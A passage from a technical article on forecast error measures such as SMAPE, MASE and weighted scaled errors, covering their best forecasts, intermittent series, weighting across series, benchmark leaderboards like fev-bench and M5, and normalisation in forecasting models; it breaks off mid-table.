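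The score therefore depends only on the ratio of the actual value to the forecast. *Ratio-based Loss Functions* (Helgerth and Christmann, 2026) surveys losses of this kind and calls a loss ratio-symmetric if it is the same for a forecast that is λ times too high and one that is λ times too low. SMAPE has this property, which is reasonable for quantities such as body weight, where a 2 kg error hardly matters for the dose of an 80 kg adult but matters a great deal for an 8 kg child. Helgerth and Christmann add that ratio-symmetry is unsuitable where errors in one direction are worse, as for a bank that can either refuse a good borrower or lend to a bad one.

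Because SMAPE levels off, it gives bad forecasts and absurd ones nearly the same score. A forecast wrong by a factor of 2 scores 67, a factor of 10 scores 164, a factor of 100 scores 196 and a factor of 1,000 scores 199.6. *Machine Learning for Predicting Chaotic Systems* (2024) includes a proof that the score approaches 200 as the forecast grows without limit.

When the distribution is narrow, all plausible errors are in the straight part of the curve, and SMAPE is almost exactly 100 times the absolute difference between the logarithms of y and f. The best forecast is then the median, because the median of the logarithms is the logarithm of the median. In wider distributions, outcomes pull on the forecast with different strengths. The pull of an outcome y is proportional to y/(y + f)², which is largest when y equals f and falls off on both sides. With a forecast of 30 in the uniform example,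 an outcome of 50 pulls 25% harder than an outcome of 10, so the best forecast is slightly above the median.

SMAPE can behave more strangely when the outcomes form two clusters. Suppose a product sells 10 units on ordinary days and 40 on promotion days. The two kinds of day are equally common, and the forecaster cannot tell in advance which is coming. The best forecast under MSE is 25, and every forecast from 10 to 40 is equally good under MAE. Forecasts of 10 and 40 both have an expected SMAPE of 60, and every forecast between them has a higher one, such as 66.7 for 20 and 65.9 for 25. SMAPE therefore rewards forecasting either 10 or 40, even though the forecast will be wrong by a factor of four half the time.

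*A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* proposes the logarithm of the ratio of forecast to actual value instead. This measure also treats ratios symmetrically, but it does not level off. When it is squared, the best forecast is the geometric mean, which is 27.5 in the uniform example. In the paper's simulations of data whose scatter grows with their level, it was far better than MAPE at choosing the right model. It does not work for intermittent series, because they contain zeros and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

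### Series that are mostly zero

If a series is zero more than half the time, its median is zero, and so is the best forecast under MASE. Modern Forecasting demonstrates this with 150 simulated values, of which about 60% are zero and the rest average 30. The first 100 values serve as history and the last 50 as the holdout. Forecasting zero gives an MAE of 12.4, and forecasting the historical average gives 15.4. But the average has the lower MSE, at 265 compared with 418 for zero. The average would be more useful for deciding how much to stock.

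The arithmetic is similar for the intermittent process that Ebrahim and El-Kotory simulated. Demand occurs in 30% of periods and averages 5 units when it does, so the expected demand is 1.5 units per period. Forecasting 1.5 gives an expected MAE of 2.1, while forecasting zero gives 1.5. A business that ordered to the zero forecast would never have the product in stock.

In *When Does Pooling Pay?*, Bai and Chu (2025) compared forecasting methods on more than 19,000 intermittent series from five public collections. They warn that measures based on absolute errors can reward the all-zero forecast. They chose their own model's settings by pinball loss at the 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles instead, since high quantiles matter for stocking decisions.

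MASE can also fail to separate good models from each other. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, tested four versions of Chronos, with between 20 million and 709 million parameters, on daily rainfall from American gauges. Each model was given 512 days and forecast the next 64. About 73% of the days were dry, so the median of a model's forecasts was zero on most days. The smallest model's MASE was exactly the same as each larger model's in 97.3% to 99.2% of the test windows. The average MASE of the 46-million-parameter model was 0.6398, the same to four decimal places as for a forecast of no rain.

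The larger models may not have been much better, because a gauge's own record contains little information about rain two months ahead. But MASE could not have shown an improvement in the probabilities. If one model gives a 20% chance of rain on a day and another a 40% chance, both have a median of zero and get the same score. A loss averaged over nine quantiles was hardly more informative, differing between models only in the third decimal place. On a day with a 27% chance of rain, the quantiles from 10% to 70% are all zero, so only the 80% and 90% quantiles can differ. Yang and colleagues recommend checking that a measure changes when the model does before quoting the measure.

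The best forecast under SMAPE is harder to predict when some days have no sales, because any positive forecast scores 200 on those days. The best positive forecast therefore depends only on the days with sales. The only alternative is to forecast zero, which scores 200 on every day with sales and, if the user counts 0/0 as perfect, 0 on the others. Suppose the best positive forecast has a SMAPE of 40 on the days with sales. Forecasting zero is then better if more than 44.4% of the days have no sales, so a zero forecast can have the lowest SMAPE even when the median is positive.

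The treatment of 0/0 can reverse the result. Consider a spare part that sells 6 units in 30% of months and none in the rest:

| Forecast | MAE | MSE | SMAPE, 0/0 counted as perfect | SMAPE, 0/0 left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 10.8 | 60 | 200 |
| 1.8, the mean | 2.52 | 7.56 | 172 | 172 |
| 6 | 4.2 | 25.2 | 140 | 140 |

The best forecast under SMAPE is zero units every month with one convention and 6 units every month with the other. The mean is the best forecast under MSE, but it ranks worst or second worst under SMAPE with either convention.

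Percentage errors modified to handle zeros have similar problems. *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (2021) uses a zero-adjusted MAPE, which scores a forecast f as f/(1 + f) when the actual value is zero and by the ordinary percentage error otherwise. The best forecast under this version is never higher than under MAPE, and it is often zero when low values dominate. The measure is also not scale-free, because of the 1 in the formula.

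### Forecasts for parts and totals

Retailers often need forecasts at several levels. A store orders for its own shelves, while its warehouse needs the total for all the stores it supplies. Planners usually require the store forecasts to add up to the warehouse forecast, a property called coherence. Mean forecasts are always coherent because the mean of a total is the sum of the means, but median forecasts generally aren't. If ten stores each independently have a 30% chance of selling one unit on a given day and otherwise sell nothing, the median for every store is 0 but the median for the total is 3.

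Kolassa's commentary *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) works through the problem for two products whose sales each follow the Gamma(2,1) distribution. The distribution of total sales depends on how the sales of the two products are related, so Kolassa considers correlations of zero, about 0.78 and about −0.66.

| | Sum of the two best forecasts | Best forecast of the total, uncorrelated | Positively correlated | Negatively correlated |
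|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| MAE | 3.356 | 3.672 | 3.420 | 3.828 |
| MAPE | 1.386 | 2.674 | 1.667 | 3.556 |

Under MAE, adding up the two forecasts gives a total between 2% and 12% too low. Under MAPE, the best forecast of the total is up to 2.6 times the sum of the two forecasts. A company that sets MAPE targets for both product managers and warehouse planners, and also requires their forecasts to agree, is therefore setting conflicting targets.

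Kolassa recommends scoring coherent forecasts by MSE or its square root. MAE and MASE are acceptable if the distributions are symmetric, but daily sales of single products in single stores are not. He would prefer forecasters to predict the joint distribution of all the series and derive each number from it, although he says that methods for scoring joint distributions are still at an early stage. Coherence may also be the wrong requirement. The stocks that protect ten stores against a shortage need not add up to the stock that protects one warehouse, because the stores rarely have unusually high demand on the same day.

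### How much the choice changes rankings

*On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (Koutsandreas, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2022) tests whether the choice of measure affects how forecasting methods rank. It compares methods by average rank in a large empirical study, using the measures common in research and business. The rankings differed only slightly between measures, especially within a family such as percentage or scaled measures.

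The two results are compatible because the size of the effect depends on how wide and lopsided the predictive distributions are. The table below shows this for lognormal distributions with a median of 100, in which the logarithm of the outcome is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A σ of 0.1 means that outcomes typically differ from the median by about 10%.

| Best forecast under | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
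|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 100.5 | 113.3 | 164.9 |
| MAE, MASE and SMAPE | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MAPE | 99.0 | 77.9 | 36.8 |

When σ is 0.1, the best forecasts under the different measures are within 1.5% of each other, so a method that does well on one measure should do well on the others. When σ is 1, the best forecast under MSE is more than four times the best under MAPE. SMAPE and MASE have the same best forecast at every σ, because a lognormal distribution is symmetric on a log scale.

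By this reasoning, one of Gneiting's examples looks less serious. The US Census Bureau planned to check its population estimates against the 2010 census using five measures, including root mean squared error and MAPE. Gneiting is right that no estimate can minimise both, but if an estimate typically misses by 3%, the best estimates for the two measures differ by little more than a tenth of a percent.

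So the finding of Koutsandreas and colleagues should hold for series that stay well above zero and have modest, fairly even errors, such as national output or total electricity demand. There is less reason to expect it for one product's daily sales in one store, for rainfall, or for any series whose median and mean are far apart. Average ranks also give every series the same weight, so a small group of lopsided series may barely affect them, even if the measures disagree completely within that group.

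The results of such a study also depend on which methods it includes. Standard methods mostly aim for the centre of the distribution, so they are likely to keep the same order under several measures. Ranking them therefore gives little indication of how much an entrant could gain by choosing forecasts to suit the measure. In Gneiting's simulation, the adaptive forecaster's absolute error was 11% lower than the statistician's, although they had the same information. An all-zero forecast is an even simpler way to gain on intermittent series, but a study can only show its advantage by including it.

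## Averaging errors over many series

On a single series, MASE and MAE always rank two methods the same way, because MASE divides both errors by the same scale. Averaged over several series, they can rank the methods differently, because dividing by different scales gives the series different weights.

### The weights inside a scale-free average

For m series with scales s₁ to sₘ,

mean MASE = (MAE₁ / s₁ + … + MAEₘ / sₘ) / m

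The average is therefore a weighted sum of the raw errors, and the weight of each series is 1 divided by m times its scale. Suppose a garden centre forecasts its daily sales of lawnmowers, which have changed by 2 units a day on average, and of tulip bulbs, which have changed by 2,000. Two models have these errors:

| | Scale | MAE, Model 1 | MAE, Model 2 | MASE, Model 1 | MASE, Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
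| Lawnmowers | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Tulip bulbs | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | | 1,001 | 1,200.5 | | |
| Mean | | 500.5 | 600.25 | 0.5 | 0.425 |

Model 2 has the better mean MASE, but its total error in units is 20% larger. The mean MASE weights an error of one lawnmower the same as an error of 1,000 bulbs, while the total weights it the same as an error of one bulb. As with the padlocks and screws, which model is cheaper depends on what the errors cost. Here Model 2 is cheaper if an error of one lawnmower costs more than 400 times as much as an error of one bulb.

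The MASE scale measures how much a series moves, not its size. If two products each sell about 100 units a day, but one typically changes by 2 units a day and the other by 20, a unit of error on the steadier product gets ten times the weight. The weight also depends on the lag. Switching to the seasonal lag multiplies the weight of the quarterly series in the earlier example by 11 in a benchmark.

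SMAPE gives unequal weight to days within a series, as well as to different series. If a shop sells 10 units on Monday and 100 on Saturday, and its forecasts are 5 too high on both days, the SMAPE is 40% for Monday and 4.9% for Saturday, so the same error counts about eight times as much on Monday.

Equal weight per series suits a researcher who wants to know which method to try on the next series, whatever its units. It also suits a water company that considers a dry reservoir as bad in a small village as in a large one. It doesn't suit an electricity supplier that buys every missing megawatt-hour at the same market price. That supplier should add up its errors in megawatt-hours and let its largest customers dominate the total.

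### Arithmetic and geometric means

Davydenko and Fildes (2016) argue in *Forecast Error Measures* that averaging MASE over series overrates the benchmark. The MASE of one series is the method's error divided by a benchmark's error. If a method halves the benchmark's error on one series and doubles it on another, the ratios are 1/2 and 2, and their arithmetic mean is 1.25. The method looks 25% worse than the benchmark even though the gain and the loss are equal in proportion.

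Their alternative, the average relative MAE (AvgRelMAE), divides the method's MAE on each series by the benchmark's MAE over the same holdout, and takes the geometric mean of the ratios:

AvgRelMAE = exp((n₁ ln r₁ + … + nₘ ln rₘ) / (n₁ + … + nₘ))

Here rᵢ is the ratio for series i, and nᵢ is the number of forecasts for it. The logarithms of 1/2 and 2 cancel, so the result is 1. The geometric mean also gives the same ranking whichever method serves as the benchmark. With the arithmetic mean, the ranking can change. If the two methods in the example trade places, the ratios become 2 and 1/2, their mean is still 1.25, and the other method now looks worse.

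Whether 1.25 is wrong depends on what the user wants to know. Suppose the benchmark misses by 10 units on each of two equally expensive products, and the method misses by 5 on one and 20 on the other. The method's total error is 25 units against 20, so it is 25% worse for anyone who pays for each unit of error. A geometric mean can be below 1 despite such a loss. If a method has a ratio of 0.9 on nine series and 2 on a tenth, the geometric mean is 0.975, although the arithmetic mean is 1.01. The geometric mean is better for describing typical relative accuracy, but the arithmetic mean is better for adding up costs, provided that the scales reflect those costs.

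An advantage of the geometric mean is that the scales do not affect the ranking. Multiplying one series' scale by ten divides every method's geometric mean by the same number, so the choice of lag and length of history does not change the order. However, the ranking still need not follow total error. In the garden centre, Model 2's errors are 0.5 and 1.2 times Model 1's, with a geometric mean of 0.77, so Model 2 wins by even more than it does on mean MASE.

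Davydenko and Fildes also object that small scales, which are likely in short series, create outliers. Removing the most extreme ratios before averaging introduces a bias, because the ratios cannot fall below zero but can rise without limit. Their own data show how much outliers can matter. A manufacturer of consumer goods had software forecasts of monthly sales for 412 products, and its experts had changed many of them. The table compares the forecasts that the experts changed with their new versions:

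| | Software forecast | After the experts' changes |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 47.9% | 56.9% |
| Median absolute percentage error | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| MASE | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| AvgRelMAE | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Of the measures here, only MAPE would lead a manager to tell the experts to stop. MASE and AvgRelMAE mostly agree, except on the upward changes, where MASE is 0.97 both before and after and AvgRelMAE shows a 4% improvement. For this company, the choice between an arithmetic and a geometric mean mattered much less than dropping percentage errors.

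With only one forecast per series, AvgRelMAE favours methods that make many tiny errors and a few enormous ones. Davydenko and Fildes give an example of two methods with equal expected squared errors, where a geometric mean of single-error ratios favours the one with more extreme errors by 31%. They consider the effect negligible with more than five forecasts per series. A worse problem is that a perfect forecast of one series makes the whole score zero, and a benchmark with no error on one series makes it infinite. This happens easily on intermittent series. If a spare part sold nothing on the last day of its history and nothing in the holdout, the naive forecast is perfect. Makridakis and colleagues gave this risk as a reason for choosing a scaled measure over relative ones in M5.

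### Testing for equal accuracy

Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, defends MASE on different grounds. A user comparing two methods needs to know whether the difference in their scores could be due to chance. The standard Diebold–Mariano test divides the average difference between the two methods' losses per period by its standard error. If the methods are equally accurate, the result should follow a standard normal distribution, which requires the losses to have a finite mean and variance. Scaled errors meet this condition whenever absolute errors do, because MASE divides every error in a series by the same number. Franses argues that MAPE and SMAPE do not meet it, because their denominators can come arbitrarily close to zero.

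He tested this on simulated series that depended equally on two random inputs. Each of two models used only one of the inputs, so neither had an advantage. Over 10,000 repetitions with 1,000 forecasts each, the test statistic followed the normal distribution for squared, absolute and scaled errors. For MAPE and SMAPE, its distribution was far from normal, so the usual significance thresholds would be wrong.

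The simulated series varied around zero, which is the worst case for percentage errors. For sales that stay well above zero, MAPE doesn't produce such extreme values, and the test should work much better. Franses also used the 1993 version of SMAPE, which has no upper limit. The M4 version has an upper limit, so its mean and variance always exist and his theoretical objection doesn't apply to it.

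His argument concerns one series followed over time, so it does not resolve the problem Davydenko and Fildes raise. Across thousands of series, the scales differ, and a few tiny ones can still make the distribution of differences between methods extremely skewed. Davydenko and Fildes therefore apply a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the logarithms of the relative MAEs instead. The test uses ranks, which makes it less sensitive to outliers.

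### Dollar weights in M5

The organisers of the M competitions have changed their weights several times. In the first three competitions, they averaged all the errors for all series and horizons together, so a series with a longer holdout counted for more. In M4, they averaged within each series first and then gave every series the same weight. For M5 they introduced the weighted RMSSE (WRMSSE):

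WRMSSE = w₁ × RMSSE₁ + … + wₘ × RMSSEₘ

The weight of a series is its share of Walmart's dollar sales (units sold times price) in the last 28 days before the holdout.

Suppose the garden centre sells 5 lawnmowers a day at $300 and 6,000 bulbs at 50 cents, for revenues of $1,500 and $3,000. The weights are 1/3 and 2/3. With these weights, the MASEs in the table above average 0.5 for Model 1 and 0.483 for Model 2. An error of one lawnmower now counts as much as an error of 500 bulbs, close to the price ratio of 600. In the plain average of MASEs, it counted as much as 1,000 bulbs. In general, the weight of one unit of error is proportional to the price times the ratio of sales to scale, so if products fluctuate roughly in proportion to their sales, a unit of error counts roughly in proportion to the product's price.

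M5 also scored the same sales at twelve levels of aggregation. The lowest level has 30,490 series, one for each product in each store, and the highest has a single series for Walmart's total sales. Teams forecast the lowest level, and the organisers added up those forecasts to get the rest. The dollars at every level add up to the same total, so each level has one twelfth of the weight. The nine levels above individual products contain only 154 of the 42,840 series but have 75% of the weight. The 30,490 series that a store manager would use to reorder stock have 8.3%. Makridakis and colleagues saw no obvious reason to weight the levels unequally, because M5 did not focus on a particular decision, but a retailer that only wanted to restock its shelves would have reason to give the lowest level more weight.

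WRMSSE weights products by revenue but ignores whether a forecast is too high or too low. If sales are 100, forecasts of 90 and 110 have the same RMSSE. The organisers list this symmetry among the measure's advantages, although a missed sale and an unsold item usually cost a shop different amounts. Revenue is also only a rough guide to what a shortage costs. A television with a thin profit margin can have more weight than a cable that earns the shop more profit.

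### How current benchmarks score and combine

*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 100 tasks from 96 datasets. Each task is a dataset with a fixed horizon and evaluation rules, and 46 tasks include additional information such as prices or promotions. The benchmark scores point forecasts by MASE with a seasonal lag, and predictive distributions by the scaled quantile loss, which is the scaled pinball loss at nine quantiles from 10% to 90%.

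Many other benchmarks use the weighted quantile loss to score forecast distributions. It adds up the pinball losses of all the series in a dataset and divides the total by the sum of the actual values, so large series dominate. Shchur and colleagues prefer the scaled version because it balances series of different sizes and extends MASE naturally. They also note that the organisers of M4 and M5 used equivalent measures. They checked that no scale in their tasks comes close to zero, and they report the size-weighted measures in a supplement.

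Their reasons concern balance between series rather than the cost of errors. fev-bench scales errors as M5 does but does not use M5's dollar weights, so a product that sells once a month counts as much as the store's best seller. The weights are even more uneven across tasks. M5's 30,490 sales series make up three tasks, for daily, weekly and monthly data, while five hourly electricity-price series make up five tasks.

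To combine results across tasks, fev-bench divides the model's error on each task by that of the seasonal naive forecast, limits the ratio to between 0.01 and 100, and takes the geometric mean. The limits prevent a nearly perfect or very bad forecast on one task from deciding the result. Subtracting the mean from 1 gives a skill score. The benchmark also reports a win rate, which is the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, averaged over tasks.

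Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) took the procedure for TIME's 98 tasks from GIFT-Eval, and it also ends in a geometric mean of ratios to the seasonal naive forecast. They first average the MASE over all series and test periods within each task. They score forecast distributions with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), calculated from quantile forecasts.

GIFT-Eval has 97 tasks, of which 55 have short horizons, 21 medium and 21 long. Some datasets appear at more than one horizon and so count more than once. Shchur and colleagues avoid this because the repeated tasks are correlated and add little information. GIFT-Eval scores point forecasts with MASE, which counts every series in a dataset equally, and distributional forecasts with the weighted quantile loss, which gives large series more weight. A model that improves only on a dataset's largest series could therefore move up the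 quantile loss ranking and hardly move in the MASE ranking.

If a task has only one series, dividing the model's score by the seasonal naive's nearly cancels the MASE scale. This leaves the model's MAE divided by the seasonal naive's, much like the ratio in AvgRelMAE. In a task with many series, the scale only sets each series' weight within the task. These benchmarks thus follow Davydenko and Fildes' advice when averaging across tasks, but not when averaging across the series within a task.

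*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single score with a separate MASE for each of eight features, such as the trend, a seasonal pattern or the response to a promotion. Its capability-focused evaluation (CaFE), published in October 2026, takes real series from GIFT-Eval and fev-bench and strengthens one feature in each. The scale always comes from the original history, so a model cannot benefit from the added variation. CaFE also measures whether a forecast changes as much as the actual values did when the feature became stronger. It takes the arithmetic mean over datasets, weighting each equally.

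Zhang and colleagues checked their rankings with unscaled errors, using the geometric mean of each model's MAE relative to the seasonal naive's. The rankings agreed closely, with about two or three of the 45 pairs among ten models changing places. But some individual results reversed. On GIFT-Eval's short horizons with a strengthened trend, the seasonal naive's average MASE is 3.92, 10% lower than the plain naive's 4.37, but by the geometric mean the plain naive is 16% ahead. This is probably because a few datasets with very high MASEs dominate the arithmetic mean.

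### What one leaderboard number means

Chronos-2, Amazon's foundation model, leads fev-bench with a skill score of 35.5% on MASE. That is, the ratio of its average scaled error to the seasonal naive's had a geometric mean of 0.645 over the benchmark's 100 tasks, weighted equally. The score does not imply that a company switching from the seasonal naive would reduce its total error by 35.5%, let alone its costs.

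The win rate measures something different from the skill score, and the two can rank methods differently. On the scaled quantile loss, AutoETS, an automatic version of exponential smoothing, wins slightly more often than LightGBM, a method that uses decision trees (33.0% against 31.8%). But AutoETS's skill score is −26.8%, while LightGBM's is 21.0%. A user who can check forecasts and discard the absurd ones might reasonably choose AutoETS, but one who runs thousands of forecasts unattended should not.

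A model's average score may include results from another model. When developers report that they trained on data from a task, fev-bench replaces their model's result with that of Chronos-Bolt, an older model. It does this for Moirai 2.0 on 28 of the 100 tasks. If a model crashes or runs out of time, fev-bench gives it the seasonal naive forecast's score. When Shchur and colleagues excluded Moirai 2.0 and the ten tasks that at least one other model had trained on, the order of the remaining models did not change.

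They also tested how much the rankings depend on the choice of tasks by drawing 1,000 random samples of 100 tasks, with replacement. Chronos-2 kept a clear lead, but either TiRex or TimesFM-2.5 could come second. Giving each domain or each data frequency the same total weight barely changed the order, though an ensemble of statistical methods overtook a neural network when yearly and quarterly data counted as much as hourly data. These checks reweight whole tasks, so they don't test the effect of giving valuable series more weight within a task.

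Changing the weights of individual series can matter more. To compare models on series with particular patterns, Qiao and colleagues gave each variable in TIME the same weight instead of each task, and the rankings no longer matched the overall ones. Three datasets of Azure cloud usage supply 3 of the 98 tasks but about 70% of the variables, so an average over variables mostly measures how well a model forecasts cloud usage. Qiao and colleagues consider the right level of aggregation an open question.

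The score is also a poor guide to the shape of the forecasts. Qiao and colleagues found that foundation models tend to predict nearly flat lines for highly variable series, and these forecasts can still score well. One TimesFM-2.5 forecast had a MASE of 0.66 although it missed the spikes that were the series' most distinctive feature.

Zhang and colleagues measured how useful an overall ranking is for choosing a model. They set aside groups of related datasets, picked the three models with the best average MASE on the rest, and checked whether these included the best model for the series they had set aside. The three included it in 138 of 211 cases (65.4%). Picking the three by their MASE for the feature prominent in those series raised this to 140, and picking them by how accurately their forecasts responded to a change in that feature raised it to 145. Knowing more about the series helped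 only slightly, and every approach missed the best model in at least 31% of cases.

A company can reduce this risk by testing the leading models on its own series, with weights that reflect what its errors cost. Chronos-2 typically takes less than a second per 100 series on fev-bench's hardware, a single mid-range graphics processor.

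## Training a model on a scale-free measure

Many current forecasting models are scale-normalised, meaning they divide each series by a measure of its own level or spread, forecast the result, and convert the forecast back to the original scale. Developers do this partly because neural networks train badly on numbers of very different sizes. The division also turns an ordinary absolute error into an error very close to MASE or SMAPE.

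### Dividing the data instead of the error

For one day's forecast f of an actual value y, with a MASE scale s,

|y − f| / s = |y/s − f/s|

The left side is the day's contribution to MASE. The right side is the absolute error after dividing the series and the forecast by s. So if a developer divides every series by its own s and trains a model on absolute errors, the average training loss is the mean MASE. In the garden centre, s is 2 for lawnmowers and 2,000 for tulip bulbs. A forecast of 5 lawnmowers when 6 sell becomes 2.5 against 3, and a forecast of 6,000 bulbs when 7,000 sell becomes 3 against 3.5. Both scaled errors are 0.5, which is also the MASE of each forecast.

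*Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (2020) uses this equivalence and divides each series by the denominator of its MASE. The division makes no difference to a model of a single series, but it matters for a global model, which uses the same parameters for many series. In the paper, a global linear model with 25 parameters forecast the 617 monthly series from the first M competition better than standard methods fitted to each series separately. One of those methods used about 1,600 parameters for the whole set.

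Shared parameters are a compromise between series, and the loss determines which series' errors count most. If the garden centre's model works on scaled data but its developer calculates the loss in units, an error of 0.5 on the scaled data adds 1 to the loss for lawnmowers and 1,000 for bulbs. With squared errors, it adds 1 and 1,000,000, so the model would learn almost entirely from bulbs.

The training loss matches MASE exactly only if the model divides each series by its MASE scale, s. Dividing by another number d gives a loss of MASE × s/d. For example, dividing by average sales gives a unit of error the same weight on two products that sell equally well, whereas MASE gives it more weight on the product with steadier sales. The choice of divisor doesn't affect the forecasts of a model flexible enough to find the median of every series, but it does affect those of a model that has to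 compromise between series.

The matching step for SMAPE is to take logarithms, since a small SMAPE is almost exactly 100 times the absolute difference between the logs of y and f. The two are still close when a forecast is wrong by a factor of 2 (66.7 against 69.3), but not for much larger errors, where SMAPE levels off. Dividing y and f by the same positive d doesn't change the difference in logs, because ln(y/d) − ln(f/d) equals ln y − ln f. Training a model on absolute errors in logs therefore approximates training it on SMAPE, whatever the divisor.

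### How the M4 winner normalised its data

Slawek Smyl, who then worked at Uber, won M4 with a method that combines exponential smoothing with a recurrent neural network. Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of a series' level and moves it part of the way towards each new value. Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, gives these formulas for a series with one seasonal pattern:

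new level = α × y/c + (1 − α) × old level

next season's factor = β × y/new level + (1 − β) × c

Here c is the seasonal factor for the current period, such as 1.5 for a December when sales are 50% above the level. Each series has its own α, β and starting seasonal factors, but many series share the network's weights. Training adjusts all of these together, so the smoothing adapts to improve the network's forecasts.

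The method then works in five steps:

1. Take a window of past values and the window that follows it, which is as long as the forecast horizon (18 months for monthly data).
2. Divide every value in both windows by the last level in the first window and by the value's own seasonal factor.
3. Take logarithms, so that most values are close to zero and outliers have less influence.
4. Let the network predict the second window from the first.
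5. Apply the exponential function to the network's output and multiply by the level and the seasonal factors.

Suppose the last level is 200, the December factor is 1.5 and the network's output for December is 0.05. The forecast is e^0.05 × 200 × 1.5, or 315. If December sales are 330, the correct output would have been ln(330/300), or 0.095, so the network's error in logs is 0.045. The SMAPE of the final forecast is 4.5%.

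Smyl divided by a level that moves with the series instead of scaling the whole history to the range from 0 to 1, because future values may fall outside that range and the early part of a series that has grown a lot shrinks to almost nothing. Scaling to that range also hides the strength of the trend, so a series that grew from 100 to 110 looks like one that grew from 100 to 200. Dividing by the latest level distinguishes them, because the first then starts at about 0.91 and the second at 0.5.

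Smyl considered SMAPE and MASE much alike, since both are absolute errors divided by something. His data had already been normalised by division, so he expected the training loss to need no normalisation of its own. In *M4 Forecasting Competition*, an earlier post on Uber's engineering blog, Smyl, Ranganathan and Pasqua (2018) called the plain absolute difference "similar enough to sMAPE and MASE" in that setting.

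When he tested the method on held-back data, its forecasts tended to be too high, so he replaced the absolute error with a pinball loss at a quantile slightly below the median. His final settings were 0.45 for quarterly series, 0.47 for weekly series and 0.49 for monthly, daily and hourly series. Yearly series kept 0.50, which is equivalent to the absolute error. If outcomes typically differ from the median by about 10%, the 0.45 quantile is only about 1.2% below the median and the 0.49 quantile about 0.25% below.

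Smyl thought the bias probably came from training the network on errors in logs while scoring its forecasts in ordinary units, but that can't be the full explanation. The log error is larger for a low forecast than for an equally distant high one. If the actual value is 100, the error is 0.69 for a forecast of 50 and 0.41 for a forecast of 150. But the median still minimises the expected absolute error in logs, so a network that found the median of every distribution would not have this bias. On data with a long upper tail, its forecasts would even be too low on average. The bias more likely arose because one network had to compromise across thousands of series, and the asymmetry of log errors would push such a compromise upwards.

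Smyl likewise dropped the denominator from the M4 interval score when he trained his model to produce prediction intervals. His intervals were the most accurate in the competition, but they were slightly too high, as actual values fell below the lower limit more often than they rose above the upper one.

Besides using normalisation, Smyl averaged the forecasts of many training runs and added a penalty that kept the level smooth. He thought it conceivable that the entry would not have won without this penalty.

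### N-BEATS and the scale-free loss

The year after M4, Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues (2019) instead left the data unscaled and trained their network, N-BEATS, directly on scale-free losses. N-BEATS is a deep stack of simple blocks. Each block produces part of the forecast and subtracts from its input the part of the history it can explain, so the next block works on what remains.

The layers in N-BEATS's blocks multiply their inputs by weights, add constants and replace negative results with zero. Apart from the effect of the constants, multiplying the input by 1,000 therefore multiplies the output by 1,000. With a plain absolute error, a series that is 1,000 times larger also changes the weights 1,000 times as much during training. SMAPE, MASE and MAPE cancel this factor by dividing the error by a number that grows with the series. N-BEATS thus removes from the error the same factor that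 Smyl's method removes from the data.

For each frequency, Oreshkin and colleagues combined 180 models by taking the median of their forecasts. A third of the models used each loss, and within each group the models differed in their random starting points and in the length of history they received, from two to seven times the horizon. The table compares the result with the leading M4 entries and the best entry that used only machine learning:

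| | SMAPE | OWA |
|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS, 180 generic and 180 interpretable models | 11.135 | 0.795 |
| Smyl's method (first in M4) | 11.374 | 0.821 |
| Combination of statistical methods by machine learning (second) | 11.720 | 0.838 |
| Best pure machine learning entry (23rd) | 12.894 | 0.915 |

The combined model in the first row includes a generic and an interpretable version of N-BEATS. Each version alone beat Smyl's method, with OWAs of 0.797 and 0.798. N-BEATS came out after M4 had ended, when the test data were public, but Oreshkin and colleagues chose its settings using the last part of the training data.

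SMAPE has the forecast in its denominator, which can make training on it unstable, so Oreshkin and colleagues treated the denominator as a constant when they calculated how to adjust the model's weights. This changes the forecast that training produces. For sales equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 50, the forecast f with the lowest expected SMAPE is about 30.5, but training with a fixed denominator gives the solution of 4f² = (10 + f)(50 + f), which is about 26.3. The gap is very small for narrow distributions, at about half a percent when outcomes typically differ from the median by 10%. The M4 data suited this method because all the values are positive and most of the series are smooth.

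Scaling the inputs as well as using scale-free losses made N-BEATS slightly worse on M4. In *Neural Forecasting at Scale*, Chatigny, Wang and colleagues (2021) re-trained the model with and without dividing each input window by its largest value, which was meant to help it forecast series from other datasets. With the scaling, the OWA of the combined model rose from 0.793 to 0.806. The increase was largest on quarterly series, from 0.792 to 0.814, and almost zero on weekly, daily and hourly series taken together. Chatigny and colleagues read this as a trade-off between accuracy on one dataset and the ability to generalise to others. All three losses are scale-free, so the scaling did not change the training objective. It must have changed the information in the inputs or how easily the network learned from them. Perhaps a series' level gives a clue to what kind of series it is, as with price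 indices that start at 100.

### Instance normalisation in current models

Foundation models must forecast series that were not in their training data, so they cannot use Smyl's method of fitting smoothing parameters to each series. Most use instance normalisation instead, which computes its statistics only from the history the user supplies. The best-known version, reversible instance normalisation (RevIN), subtracts the mean of that history, divides by its standard deviation, and reverses both steps on the output. For a shop with sales of 8, 10, 9, 12 and 11, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so a model output of 0.7 becomes a forecast of 11.

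Ahmed, Krompaß and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study on How Data Normalization Affects Zero-Shot Generalization*, found that developers often adopt RevIN without giving a reason. The researchers pretrained small versions of four foundation models from scratch, using six ways of normalising the data and no normalisation at all. They left out one dataset each time (weather, electricity or Turkish power demand) and tested the model on it 24 hours ahead. The table gives the average MASE on the datasets left out, for RevIN, three of the alternatives and raw data:

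| | RevIN | Standardised by dataset | Scaled to 0–1 by dataset | Divided by mean absolute value | Raw data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
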